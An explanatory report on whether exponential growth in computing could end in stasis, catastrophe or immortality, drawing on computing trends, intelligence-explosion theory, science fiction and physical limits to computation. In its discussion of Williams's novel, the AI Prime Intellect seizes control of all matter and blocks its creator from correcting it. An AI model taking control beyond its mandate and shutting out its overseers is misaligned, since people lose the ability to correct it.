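# Where vast growth in computing power might end: stasis, catastrophe or immortality

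## What vast growth in computing means, and the three endpoints

Calculating machines have been getting faster and cheaper for more than a century. Novelists, physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have written about what would happen to the world if computing power grew by many more factors of a trillion. Most of their answers are of three kinds: the world stops changing, humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, or people stop dying. Some of these writers were telling stories, but others were making predictions, and it takes a long argument to get from a number of operations per second to a permanent condition of human life.

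### What is growing

Computing power is the number of elementary operations, such as additions, that one machine, or all machines together, can perform per second. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) used a person with pencil and paper as the unit. Anyone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. By then, machines had improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard. Any such figure is rough because Nordhaus had to combine measures of quite different work. Early machines could do little but add, while modern ones run flight simulations and search the web.

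Price-performance is the computing power that a unit of money buys, after inflation. Our World in Data charts it as operations per second per dollar in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that price-performance for AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. For example, in 2025 dollars, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, but it does roughly 200 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on the makers' specification sheets, and real work can run much slower, depending on memory, networking and software.

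Total computing power can grow faster than price-performance because people can spend more. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending cannot keep growing so much faster than the economy for long, so a forecast that extends the growth of total computing power needs a different defence from one that extends price-performance.

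Moore's law is narrower than either. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. Each point gave the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. The number was doubling every year, and Moore extended the line to 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, the engineer Carver Mead named the law, and the industry adopted it as a target, which helped make it come true. Moore had seen no reason for the original rate to change for at least ten years, but had called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", in a passage that the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan reprints in *Moore's Law proposed*.

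Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, not in operations or price, though people often use the term for all growth in computing. The research centre imec notes in *Is Moore's law dead?* that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper, so the transistor count could keep doubling while price-performance stalls. Another source of gains is algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result from fewer operations. It can make a machine more useful without making it faster.

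### A sum with a hundred doublings

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. An increase of 10^30, which is a trillion times a trillion times a million, is 30 orders of magnitude, or just under 100 doublings. At one doubling every two years, it takes about 200 years.

How long a 10^30-fold increase in computing power would take depends heavily on the growth rate. It would take about 170 years if power doubled every 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI chip performance per dollar, and about 75 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The size of the target matters much less. A forecaster who misjudges the computing a feat requires by a factor of a thousand is off by only ten doublings, or 20 years at the two-year pace. Such forecasts can therefore look robust even when nobody knows the requirement, but they are robust only while the doubling continues. Starting from today's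 machines, a 10^30-fold increase would require more than twice the 41 to 46 doublings implied by Nordhaus's range for all progress since pencil and paper.

### Two ideas that link faster machines to an endpoint

Faster computing alone would not end history or cure ageing. Most writers who link it to these outcomes assume that it will first produce machines that can think better than people, and two terms now refer to that step.

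The first is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines at a growing pace. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make humanity redundant. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term more modestly, for AI-driven progress that achieves years of AI advances in months or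 less. They concentrate on a loop driven by better software alone, since new chips and factories take years to build.

The second term is the singularity, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence takes over from people in driving progress, and their existing models of the world no longer apply. He listed four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the last depend on better hardware. John von Neumann had earlier used the word for accelerating technology in general, but Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

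In mathematics, a singularity has a more definite meaning. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is an AI system's ability and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. Ability grows exponentially if r equals 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if r is greater than 1. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects ability to become literally infinite. Something will probably stop the real process first, and growth may flatten out at a level many orders of magnitude above where it began. So even a successful intelligence explosion need not go on forever, and it doesn't determine what sort of world follows.

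### Stasis, catastrophe and immortality

In this report, an endpoint is a lasting condition of the world that a writer expects vast computing power to lead to. Stasis means that technology, institutions or human life stop changing fundamentally. Catastrophe means that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Immortality means that people have no fixed limit on their lifespan, whether they live as bodies or as software. Living as software relies on whole brain emulation, also called uploading, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer.

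Living "without a fixed limit" is a weaker condition than living "for ever". In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) calculates that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Such a person would not age but would eventually have a fatal accident. An upload could reduce this risk by keeping backup copies, but its survival would still depend on someone running the computers.

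Vinge describes all three endpoints in his short essay. If nobody automates hardware design, he wrote, hardware performance levels off, and the result is a golden age that is also an end of progress. If superhuman machines arrive, humanity could go extinct. If everything goes as well as anyone could ask, people can live as long as the universe can be made to last. But Vinge saw a problem even in this case, because a mind that lives for thousands of years without growing "would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

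That case combines immortality and stasis in one individual, and a whole society could combine them too. If nobody dies, the people who hold office and property need never hand them on, and the opinions of the first undying generation may never be replaced. Stasis can also overlap with catastrophe. A tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow is static, and it is also a catastrophe because it has deprived humanity of its prospects. If its subjects did not age, it would combine all three endpoints.

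### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom divides the long-run possibilities differently, into four families. Extinction, in the sense he concentrates on, means that humanity dies out with no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology permanently levels off at about today's level or somewhat above it, and life stays within what he calls the human condition. Posthumanity is anything beyond that condition, and a world qualifies if it meets any one of several tests, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people with mental capacities far outside the present human range.

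Bostrom's list doesn't match the three endpoints because the two are based on different criteria. Bostrom classifies futures by their level of technological development, which his graphs show as lines that rise, fall or flatten against a band marked as the human condition. The three endpoints are classified by what lasts. Extinction fits both schemes, as the plainest form of catastrophe. Recurrent collapse matches none of the endpoints, since a world that keeps collapsing and recovering never settles.

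Bostrom's plateau resembles stasis but is narrower. He would class a static society of thousand-year-olds as posthuman, because its members live so long. A permanent surveillance state over people who live and die much as they do now would be one of his plateaus, which he considers improbable as a group. By the definitions above, it could also be a catastrophe. Bostrom covers that overlap with a separate term, "existential disaster", for something that either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. This is close to what catastrophe means here.

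Posthumanity fits the three endpoints worst. Most of its tests have nothing to do with death, and none requires change to stop. A civilisation of a trillion mortal people that kept growing and changing forever would count as posthuman without reaching stasis, catastrophe or immortality. Open-ended change is a possible future that the three endpoints leave out, and it is easy to forget when most of the literature is about endings.

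### The four steps of a forecast

A forecast that starts from growing computing power and finishes at an endpoint needs four things to be true:

1. Computing keeps growing.
2. The growth buys new abilities.
3. The abilities change the world.
4. The change settles into a lasting state.

Each can fail even if the ones before it hold. Vinge described a world with very powerful hardware in which no machine ever "wakes up", so that growth delivers superb signal processing and little else. Against this, Bostrom proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that as long as research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He notes that the conjecture could be false if a technology is consistent with physics but too difficult for anyone ever to develop.

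As Bostrom points out, having an ability is also different from using it, and using it may change less than expected. The economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly during the slowdown in productivity growth that many countries have seen since the mid-2000s. They suspect that problems with skills and organisation explain the slowdown. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems that are superhuman at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to be satisfied.

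The new state then has to last, and the endpoints differ greatly in what that takes. Extinction needs no upkeep, but stasis and immortality last only if something keeps preventing change or death. A static world with a 1% chance of breaking down in any century has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. For it to be permanent, its risk of breakdown must keep shrinking towards zero fast enough.

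A forecast of catastrophe may also depend little on the next hundred doublings of computing power, because better software alone might drive an intelligence explosion on roughly the hardware that exists now. Forecasts that do need every step in the chain become less likely with each one. If each of four steps has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is only about 41%.

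Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps:

| Kind of evidence | Step it bears on | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Growth; lasting state | How much computing matter and energy allow, and for how long |
| History of computing | Growth; change in the world | How fast computing grew, and whether societies changed along with it |
| Complexity theory and measurement | New abilities | Which problems yield to more operations, and which hardly do |
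| Laboratory and mortality data | New abilities; change in the world | How near anyone is to emulating a brain, and whether lives are getting longer |
| Observed incidents | Change in the world | What harm capable machines have done so far |
| Long-run models | Lasting state | Whether growth levels off, and whether values or institutions could stay fixed |
| Past forecasts | All four | How well earlier forecasters did with claims like these |
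| Expert surveys | All four | What informed people expect, which may be wrong |
| Fiction | Change in the world; lasting state | What an endpoint might be like to live in, though not how likely it is |

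## Fiction: the stories and what they can show

Fiction writers had described all three endpoints by the end of 1956, when the fastest computers did some tens of thousands of operations a second. The six main works below date from 1953 to 2005. Each has enough detail for a reader to ask how much computing power it assumes and what else had to happen before the end came. In most of them, the decisive step comes from something other than computing power.

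### Immortality in Asimov and Egan

Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) tells the future of the human race in a series of short scenes. In each one, somebody asks a computer whether entropy can be reversed. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. It increases until the stars go dark, and people want to stop it. Each computer answers that it does not yet have enough data.

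Asimov describes his computers by size and never gives their speed. In 2061 Multivac has miles of underground machinery. A far more complicated machine later fits inside a family spaceship. A later one is a globe two feet across with most of its bulk in hyperspace, and another after that exists outside space. By then people have long since stopped building the machines. Each one spends a million years or more gathering the data to design a better successor. This is Good's feedback loop, nine years before Good described it, but too slow to be called an explosion.

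By the third scene, some 20,000 years on, one of these machines has ended old age and death. Asimov does not explain how. He focuses on the result, a population that doubles every ten years. One character works out that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a century and a million in a thousand years. The first figure is right, but a million galaxies would take only 20 doublings, or 200 years, and people would fill all hundred billion galaxies in the story in about 365 years. If undying people kept having children at that rate, they would run out of room in what is, for them, a very short time. In the next scene, they have nearly stopped having children. Their bodies lie on the planets, cared for by machines, while their minds drift between the stars.

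Ten trillion years later, the stars are dead and the last human minds have merged with the computer. It finishes comparing all the data it ever collected, finds out how to reverse entropy, and starts a new universe. Asimov doesn't explain the method. The ending relies on an earlier machine having told its users that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, but physicists may yet find that this one is. Asimov also describes each person losing a separate identity in the merger. He calls this a gain, but a reader could as easily call it death, so it is unclear whether anyone survives to benefit from the answer.

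Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) has much slower machines. Its main character, Paul Durham, keeps making uploads of himself, which the novel calls Copies. According to Egan's (2007) synopsis, the Copies run seventeen times slower than real time. Even at that speed, the software has to save computation by simulating a room in detail only where the Copy is looking. Durham also wants a simulated world with its own chemistry, large enough for life to develop, which would need more computing power than all the computers on Earth could provide.

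Like any upload, a Copy also lasts only as long as somebody keeps its computer running. Egan avoids both problems with the Dust Theory, which treats a mind as a pattern of successive states. It holds that the pattern exists wherever those states can be found, in any order, even scattered through the universe like dust. Durham therefore has to compute only the first moments of Elysium, a virtual city for the rich. He can then switch the hardware off and the city is supposed to continue, so its survival depends on metaphysics rather than computing.

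Egan goes through the weak points of the plot in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers that he began in 2007. He concedes that one of Durham's main experiments would almost certainly be impossible. Durham jumps a Copy's mind ten seconds ahead and then computes the states in between backwards, but nobody could find the state at ten seconds without first computing the thousands of states that lead up to it. A critic makes the same objection in *Dust*. Egan adds that the experiments would prove nothing even if they worked, because the Copy's final state is determined in advance.

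He takes the theory itself "not very seriously", though he knows of no purely logical refutation. He doubts it because the real universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer existed, observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those who live under uniform physical laws, yet people do live under such laws.

The mathematician Yair Glasner found another error. Elysium runs on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change step by step according to one fixed rule. Durham starts the grid in a "Garden-of-Eden" state, one that no earlier state could have produced. He reasons that if he later traces his history back to that state, it must be the only history he could have had. But Edward Moore and John Myhill had proved that an automaton has Garden-of-Eden states only if two different states can sometimes lead to the same next one. A state in such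 a grid may therefore have more than one possible past, so Durham cannot in general trace his history back.

### Stasis in Clarke and Williams

Arthur C. Clarke set *The City and the Stars* (1956) in Diaspar, the last city on Earth, where nothing has changed for a billion years. Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) calls it "a high-tech monument to stasis". A central computer stores the inhabitants. According to the reviewer Mal Warwick, ten million people are awake at any time, while hundreds of millions more exist only in the city's Memory Banks. Those who tire of life go back into storage, and the machine gives them new bodies many thousands of years later. Clarke doesn't say how much computing this takes. The city needs an enormous and very reliable memory, but nothing in the plot requires the computer to become cleverer.

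The stasis was the choice of the city's founders, not the result of the computer. Late in the novel, Clarke reveals that they redesigned human nature to fit, removing ambition and the stronger passions so that people would be content with what they had. They also left a way out. The hero, Alvin, is a "Unique", a person who has never lived before. Gaydosik (2019), in *The City and the Stars*, notes that the city has produced only fifteen new people in its whole history, about one every 67 million years. Alvin is not afraid of the world outside, so he leaves, and his return ends the city's isolation.

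Clarke does not say how a machine could keep working for so long. Diaspar's risk of breaking down could be at most about one in 14 million per century for it to have an even chance of lasting a billion years.

Roger Williams is much more specific about hardware in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel he wrote in 1994 from a 1982 outline and published online in 2002. In the novel, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer from ten million processors, each more than ten thousand times faster than a human nerve cell. Williams explains in his technical notes that he treated each processor as equivalent to a thousand neurons, which gives ten billion neurons, his figure for a human brain. He had in mind a slow version of a chip from the early 1980s. If each processor managed a million instructions a second, the whole machine did about 10^13, and graphics cards for home gaming now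 exceed that. Williams wrote that private individuals would before long use comparable hardware to play games and balance their chequebooks.

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, too, the hardware alone does not bring about the end. Williams invents a piece of physics, the Correlation Effect, which lets chips signal to each other faster than light. The machine, Prime Intellect, learns to use the same effect to rearrange matter anywhere. It must also obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids it to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction, the second makes it obey them, and the third makes it preserve itself. Once it can prevent every death, the First Law obliges it to do so. It ends up holding the universe as data, within a limit that Transhumanism Wiki gives as 10^81 bits. Trillions of people then live in "Cyberspace", where they can have nearly anything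 they ask for except a lasting death. The heroine, who once managed to stay dead for 56 hours, is the only person there who has been dead for any length of time.

The result is immortality and stasis together. Lawrence sees that something is wrong but cannot repair it, because the Laws as he wrote them deny him access. In an essay on the novel, Williams argues that endless life would have become dull anyway, because people enjoy an activity while it is changing them and stop when they have mastered it. He bases this on a small and unusual sample, the expert card counters he sat with in casinos, who were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. His other argument doesn't depend on psychology. Anyone who lives for ever and keeps growing, in memory or in offspring, will fill the available space and must then shrink by forgetting or starting over. Even a store of 10^81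 bits would be full after 269 doublings from a single bit, which would take under 27,000 years at one doubling a century.

Williams considers having the machines rewire people to be happy with a steady state, but doubts that those people would still be human. In Clarke's story, the founders of Diaspar did more or less this to its people. Williams does not find his own story's account of AI development very realistic. He also expects a real singularity to level off far below Prime Intellect, since even a very clever machine cannot exploit physical effects that don't exist.

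A society can also stop changing without anyone storing minds. The January 2026 essay *What if ASI Leads to Stasis?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) takes its picture of a fixed social order from Nick Harkaway's detective novel *Titanium Noir*. In the novel, a few very rich people control a treatment that makes them young again. They grow older, larger and more powerful while everyone else lives a normal lifespan. The treatment is a drug and doesn't depend on vast computing power, so anyone who applies the picture to superintelligence has to explain separately why the machines would serve so few people for so long. The novel can't settle that question, which is the problem of lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that they last for a very long time.

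### Catastrophe in Clarke and Stross

Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" first appeared in a 1953 anthology (Tearle, 2022, *A Summary and Analysis of Arthur C. Clarke's 'The Nine Billion Names of God'*). In the story, a Tibetan monastery hires a computer to print every possible name of God, each at most nine letters long in a special alphabet. The monks have been writing out the list for three centuries and expect it to take 15,000 years by hand. They believe that when they finish, humanity will have served its purpose and God will end the universe. Two American engineers run the machine for three months, then slip away just before the job finishes because they fear what the monks will do when nothing happens. On the road down, they see the stars going out.

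The story involves very little computing. Listing nine billion names in three months, at 20 hours a day, takes about 1,400 names a second. That is some 60,000 times faster than the monks, or about 16 doublings. Clarke could end the world with so little computing because he kept the list short. With an alphabet of about 13 letters, names of up to nine letters come to roughly the right number. One of the engineers has nightmares that the monks will want longer words, and names of twenty letters would have kept the same machine busy for hundreds of billions of years.

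Clarke does not explain why completing the list makes the stars go out, and the story would be worse if he did. The computer's work leads to the catastrophe only because the monks are right about God. But the engineers' attitude is realistic. Both assume the monks are wrong, and they argue only about how the monks will react to the disappointment. One remembers a preacher in Louisiana who announced that the world would end the following Sunday. Hundreds of people believed him, and some sold their homes. When nothing happened, they didn't turn nasty, but decided he had miscalculated and went on believing. The engineers have good grounds for doubt, since every earlier prophecy of this kind had failed, but in Clarke's story the prophecy is true.

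Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is the only one of the six works in which the growth of computing itself drives the disaster. It follows one family through the 21st century and beyond. According to Fourmilab's review, computing power keeps growing exponentially until a substantial fraction of the solar system's mass has become computronium, matter engineered to do as much computing as its mass and energy supply allow. Early in the book, the narrator puts the threshold for the singularity at a million instructions per second for every gram of matter in the solar system. The planets have a total mass of about 2 × 10^27 kilograms, so the threshold for them alone is about 2 × 10^36 instructions per second.

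In Stross's novel, software companies and heavily altered uploads build an economy that ordinary people cannot follow, let alone compete in. Their descendants take the inner planets apart for raw material, though nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. The remaining humans move to Saturn and later look for a way out of the solar system. This is a catastrophe of lost prospects rather than extinction, and it is milder than most because some people survive and keep travelling. Stross assumes that engineers can turn a planet into a computer, and that minds with that much computing power would still want more.

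Fourmilab's reviewer describes the scenario in *Accelerando* as essentially that of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has forecast a singularity for this century. The novel's agreement with Kurzweil is therefore not evidence that he is right.

### How much weight a story can bear

*Many Zeros Ahead*, a short piece in the March 2001 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine for computer scientists, starts from the claim that science-fiction writers have forecast the future much better than futurists. It then tells two stories. In the first, kindly robots protect humans as an endangered species, but the humans lose the will to live and die out. The robots, proud of their own future, then learn that giant cockroaches will replace them. In the second, advancing glaciers kill the last people, and alien explorers reconstruct the human race from a reel of film that turns out to be a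 Disney cartoon. Clarke had used much the same plot as this second story in "History Lesson" (1949).

*Many Zeros Ahead* is at least half a joke, but its opening claim could be tested by collecting both groups' predictions and counting the hits and misses. The piece contains no such count. Its two endings also contradict each other, since the last human dies among robots in one and on a glacier in the other.

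In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the main reason a story cannot supply a probability. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one. Each scene adds more choices, and once the whole set of choices has a short name such as *The Matrix*, it starts to look like a single idea. People who then ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skip the hardest part of forecasting, which is to work out which few possibilities, out of an enormous number, deserve attention at all.

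People also remember stories as if they had happened. Yudkowsky noticed himself doing so when somebody cited one of Vinge's characters as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing as if the man were real.

Novelists also choose endings that hold readers' interest. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win. Clarke came close in his story about the monks, but he stopped at the moment the stars went out. Stories about stasis are distorted in the same way. A world where nothing changes has no plot, so Alvin has to leave Diaspar and Prime Intellect has to break down. The fall of static societies in novels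 is therefore poor evidence that real ones would fall.

Readers also need characters they can follow. Asimov's Zee Prime is a disembodied mind that roams among galaxies, yet he has human feelings such as curiosity, disappointment and homesickness. Fiction also tends to skip the duller stages of history. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted in Willison (2023), found it strange that so many novelists had written about life after a singularity but none, as far as he knew, had foreseen what would almost surely come first: machines with very slight intelligence that millions of people could use at almost no cost. Williams came closer than Knuth allows, because Lawrence's early machines chat with visitors and look up facts, with about the experience of a ten-year-old. But Lawrence keeps them in the laboratory and at public demonstrations, and ordinary people never get one of their own.

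The stories are still useful. Other people can check a plot that is worked out in detail, and Glasner could find Egan's mistake only because Egan had said exactly how Elysium was to start. A plot can also expose an assumption hidden in a bare forecast. The forecast that computers will cure ageing leaves out population growth, which fills whole galaxies in Asimov's story. A rule against letting people come to harm may be safe only while the machine following it has limited power, and Prime Intellect can apply it to everyone for ever. Sometimes the author misses the assumption. Egan's biggest regret about *Permutation City* is that he let characters evolve intelligent life in a simulation without asking what the experience would be like for the billions of creatures that suffered and died along the way.

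A story can also disprove a claim that something is impossible in principle, if every step in the story is possible. In most of these six works, at least one step is not known to be possible. Asimov reverses entropy, Egan relies on dust, and Williams invents a force.

A novelist's opinions can differ from what the novel depicts. Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in 2011 because readers of *Accelerando* kept taking him for a believer. He doesn't claim to prove that the singularity, uploading or a simulated universe is impossible. He first argues that human-equivalent AI, and therefore superhuman AI, is unlikely because human intelligence evolved to keep a particular animal alive. He adds that customers want machines that understand hints and do the work, not ones with moods and wishes of their own, and that if such machines were conscious, people might restrict research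 on them as they do with human embryos. Second, he thinks uploading may be possible, but he expects it to set off a religious war and suspects that the body and its surroundings would be harder to reproduce than the mind. Third, he argues that nobody inside a simulated universe could show that it was simulated, so the idea is no guide to how to live.

None of these arguments depends on how fast computers are, so further doublings in speed would not weaken them. But several large AI companies have since made human-level or superhuman AI their declared goal, which counts heavily against the idea that nobody would want to build it. One reader objected in a comment under the essay that he would build a self-interested AI tomorrow if he could, and knew half a dozen others who would too. Stross's narrower point, that most buyers would prefer an obedient machine to a wilful one, is more plausible,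 though engineers might still make a wilful one.

A week later Stross traced part of this thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a reader on the forum LessWrong suspected Stross of using guilt by association, and pointed out that nobody expects geometers to be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) makes a similar but broader charge. He argues that talk of superintelligence and the singularity draws its plots from science fiction and its hopes, including that of living for ever, from religion. In his account, novelists take ideas from the laboratory, and engineers who grew up on the novels set out to build what they read about. This exchange can inspire good work, but it can also lead people to stop questioning a few familiar ideas. Grba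 accepts science fiction as a source of metaphors and thought experiments, but not as foresight, because writers produce it as popular drama.

An idea borrowed from fiction can still be true, but agreement about it is less convincing when people got it from the same source. If a thousand engineers expect a singularity and most of them read the same dozen novels at fifteen, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements. Grba also has objections that don't depend on where the idea came from. He points out that nobody has shown that computation can reproduce human intelligence in full, and that some researchers regard thought as something only living bodies do. He also finds no grounds for the belief that people can use material technology to escape the limits of material existence.

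The opposite mistake is to dismiss a claim because it sounds like a novel. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, gives an example from H. G. Wells. In *The World Set Free* (1914), Wells described atomic bombs, though he wrongly had them burn for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt in a letter to take such a weapon seriously. If Roosevelt had first come across the idea in Wells, he might have dismissed the letter as science fiction.

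Wells is a hand-picked example. Writers have imagined many weapons that nobody ever built, so his case doesn't show how often fiction comes true. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on that. They advise readers not to count the novels as evidence either way and to look at the technology itself, which for Roosevelt meant asking physicists about uranium.

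## Physics: how far computing can grow and whether it can last for ever

Physicists can calculate limits for computers that nobody yet knows how to build, because every computer is a physical object with some energy, size and temperature. From these they can roughly estimate how fast it could run and how much data it could store. Similar calculations for the whole universe bear on whether anything could go on computing, or living, for ever.

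### Energy limits speed, and entropy limits memory

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd worked out the limits for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. He called it the ultimate laptop.

To switch a bit from 0 to 1, a machine has to move from one physical state to a clearly different one. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives the least time this can take, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) contains a short proof. A quantum state is a blend of states with definite energies E_n, in proportions that add up to one. Let S be the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t. S begins at 1 and has to reach 0 before the two states are perfectly distinguishable. Its real part is the weighted average of cos(E_n t/ħ), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For every x from zero upwards, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting E_n t/ħ in place of x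 and averaging gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level. When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, so 2Et/(πħ) must be at least 1. The change therefore takes at least πħ/2E seconds.

Lloyd argued that a computer with energy E can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many processors does not change the total, because each one slows down in proportion. A kilogram can supply at most 9 × 10^16 joules, the energy equivalent of its whole mass by E = mc², so the ultimate laptop can do at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

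Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a gap in this argument. The theorem limits how quickly a system can pass through distinguishable states, but a quantum computer need not reach a new one at every step. Jordan designed a computation that moves through its steps like a broad wave along a line, with each stage overlapping heavily with the one before. It can perform any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states, and its speed relative to its energy has no upper limit. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order. The design needs a lot of hardware because its clock has a separate quantum bit for every step. Jordan concluded that a true speed limit must also take into account limits on information density and signal speed.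 Lloyd's figure is therefore a good guide to machines that work in distinct steps, as all ordinary computers do, but the theorem doesn't prove it for every possible machine.

Memory has a separate limit, set by entropy. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Its greatest possible entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so its memory is that entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated the maximum memory of a kilogram of matter in a litre by treating all of it as radiation, and got about 2 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees.

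### From a present chip to Lloyd's bound

A current AI chip does very roughly 10^15 operations per second. Lloyd's bound is 5.4 × 10^35 times higher, which is about 119 doublings, or 238 years at one doubling every two years. This overstates the gap, because multiplying two numbers takes many operations on single bits. If it takes a thousand, the gap is ten doublings smaller.

Lloyd did a similar calculation from the laptops of his own day and got 250 years, but he thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would continue that long. He also warned that even ingenious engineers might never reach the bound. The machine would have to turn all its matter into energy and keep exact control of it, and Lloyd compared the result to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to remove its errors. Even at one error per ten billion operations, that would mean passing 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's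 output, through a surface of 100 square centimetres.

Some quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy with which those bits interact. But that energy is tiny, and nearly all the energy in any real machine is in the mass of its particles, where it is unavailable for computing.

Lloyd's more modest estimate is for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations per second. This is 83 doublings above a present-day chip. A 10^30-fold increase would take the chip to 10^45 operations per second, a hundred thousand times more than the kilogram could perform. Lloyd also foresaw a problem with reading the memory. At 10^12 bits per second, reading just 10^23 bits once would take thousands of years.

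### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

Engineers will meet the Landauer limit, which concerns heat, much sooner than Lloyd's bound on speed. In the early 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must give off a minimum amount of heat. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states of the world never lead to the same later state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so some trace of the old value must survive elsewhere. If that trace goes into the random motion of molecules, it is heat. Each erased bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

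Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, some 35,000 times the minimum. Whole chips use more energy per operation, because each arithmetic operation needs many transistors and the chip also has to move data. In his blog post *reversible*, the astronomer Greg Laughlin notes that Nvidia's B200 chip does 20 million billion low-precision operations per second on a kilowatt. That is 5 × 10^-14 joules per operation, or 17 million times the energy needed to erase one bit.

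Supercomputers would have to become 17 million times more efficient to reach the Landauer limit, which takes 24 doublings. Laughlin reports in an earlier post, *Bit operations*, that their efficiency rose about a thousandfold in twenty years. At that pace, they would reach the limit in about fifty years. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers doubts that the pace will hold because he thinks present chip designs are already near their practical limits.

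Engineers could get past the Landauer limit by not erasing anything. A NOT operation loses no information, since its input can be worked out from its output, but an AND operation loses some because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation using only reversible steps. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards until its memory returns to its starting state. This takes extra time and memory, but in principle only the input and output have to use energy. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. Nobody has yet made the method work at scale, and Laughlin thinks that growth beyond the next decade or two may depend on it.

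Even reversible computing needs energy to correct errors, because a correction turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which is a kind of erasure. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy needed per step at roughly ε log(1/ε) times the energy needed to erase one bit, where ε is the chance of an error. This falls as machines become more reliable but never reaches zero, so a longer computation always needs more energy. Still, with one error in 10^15 steps, a machine could do about 20 trillion steps with the energy needed to erase a single bit, a gain equal to another 44 doublings.

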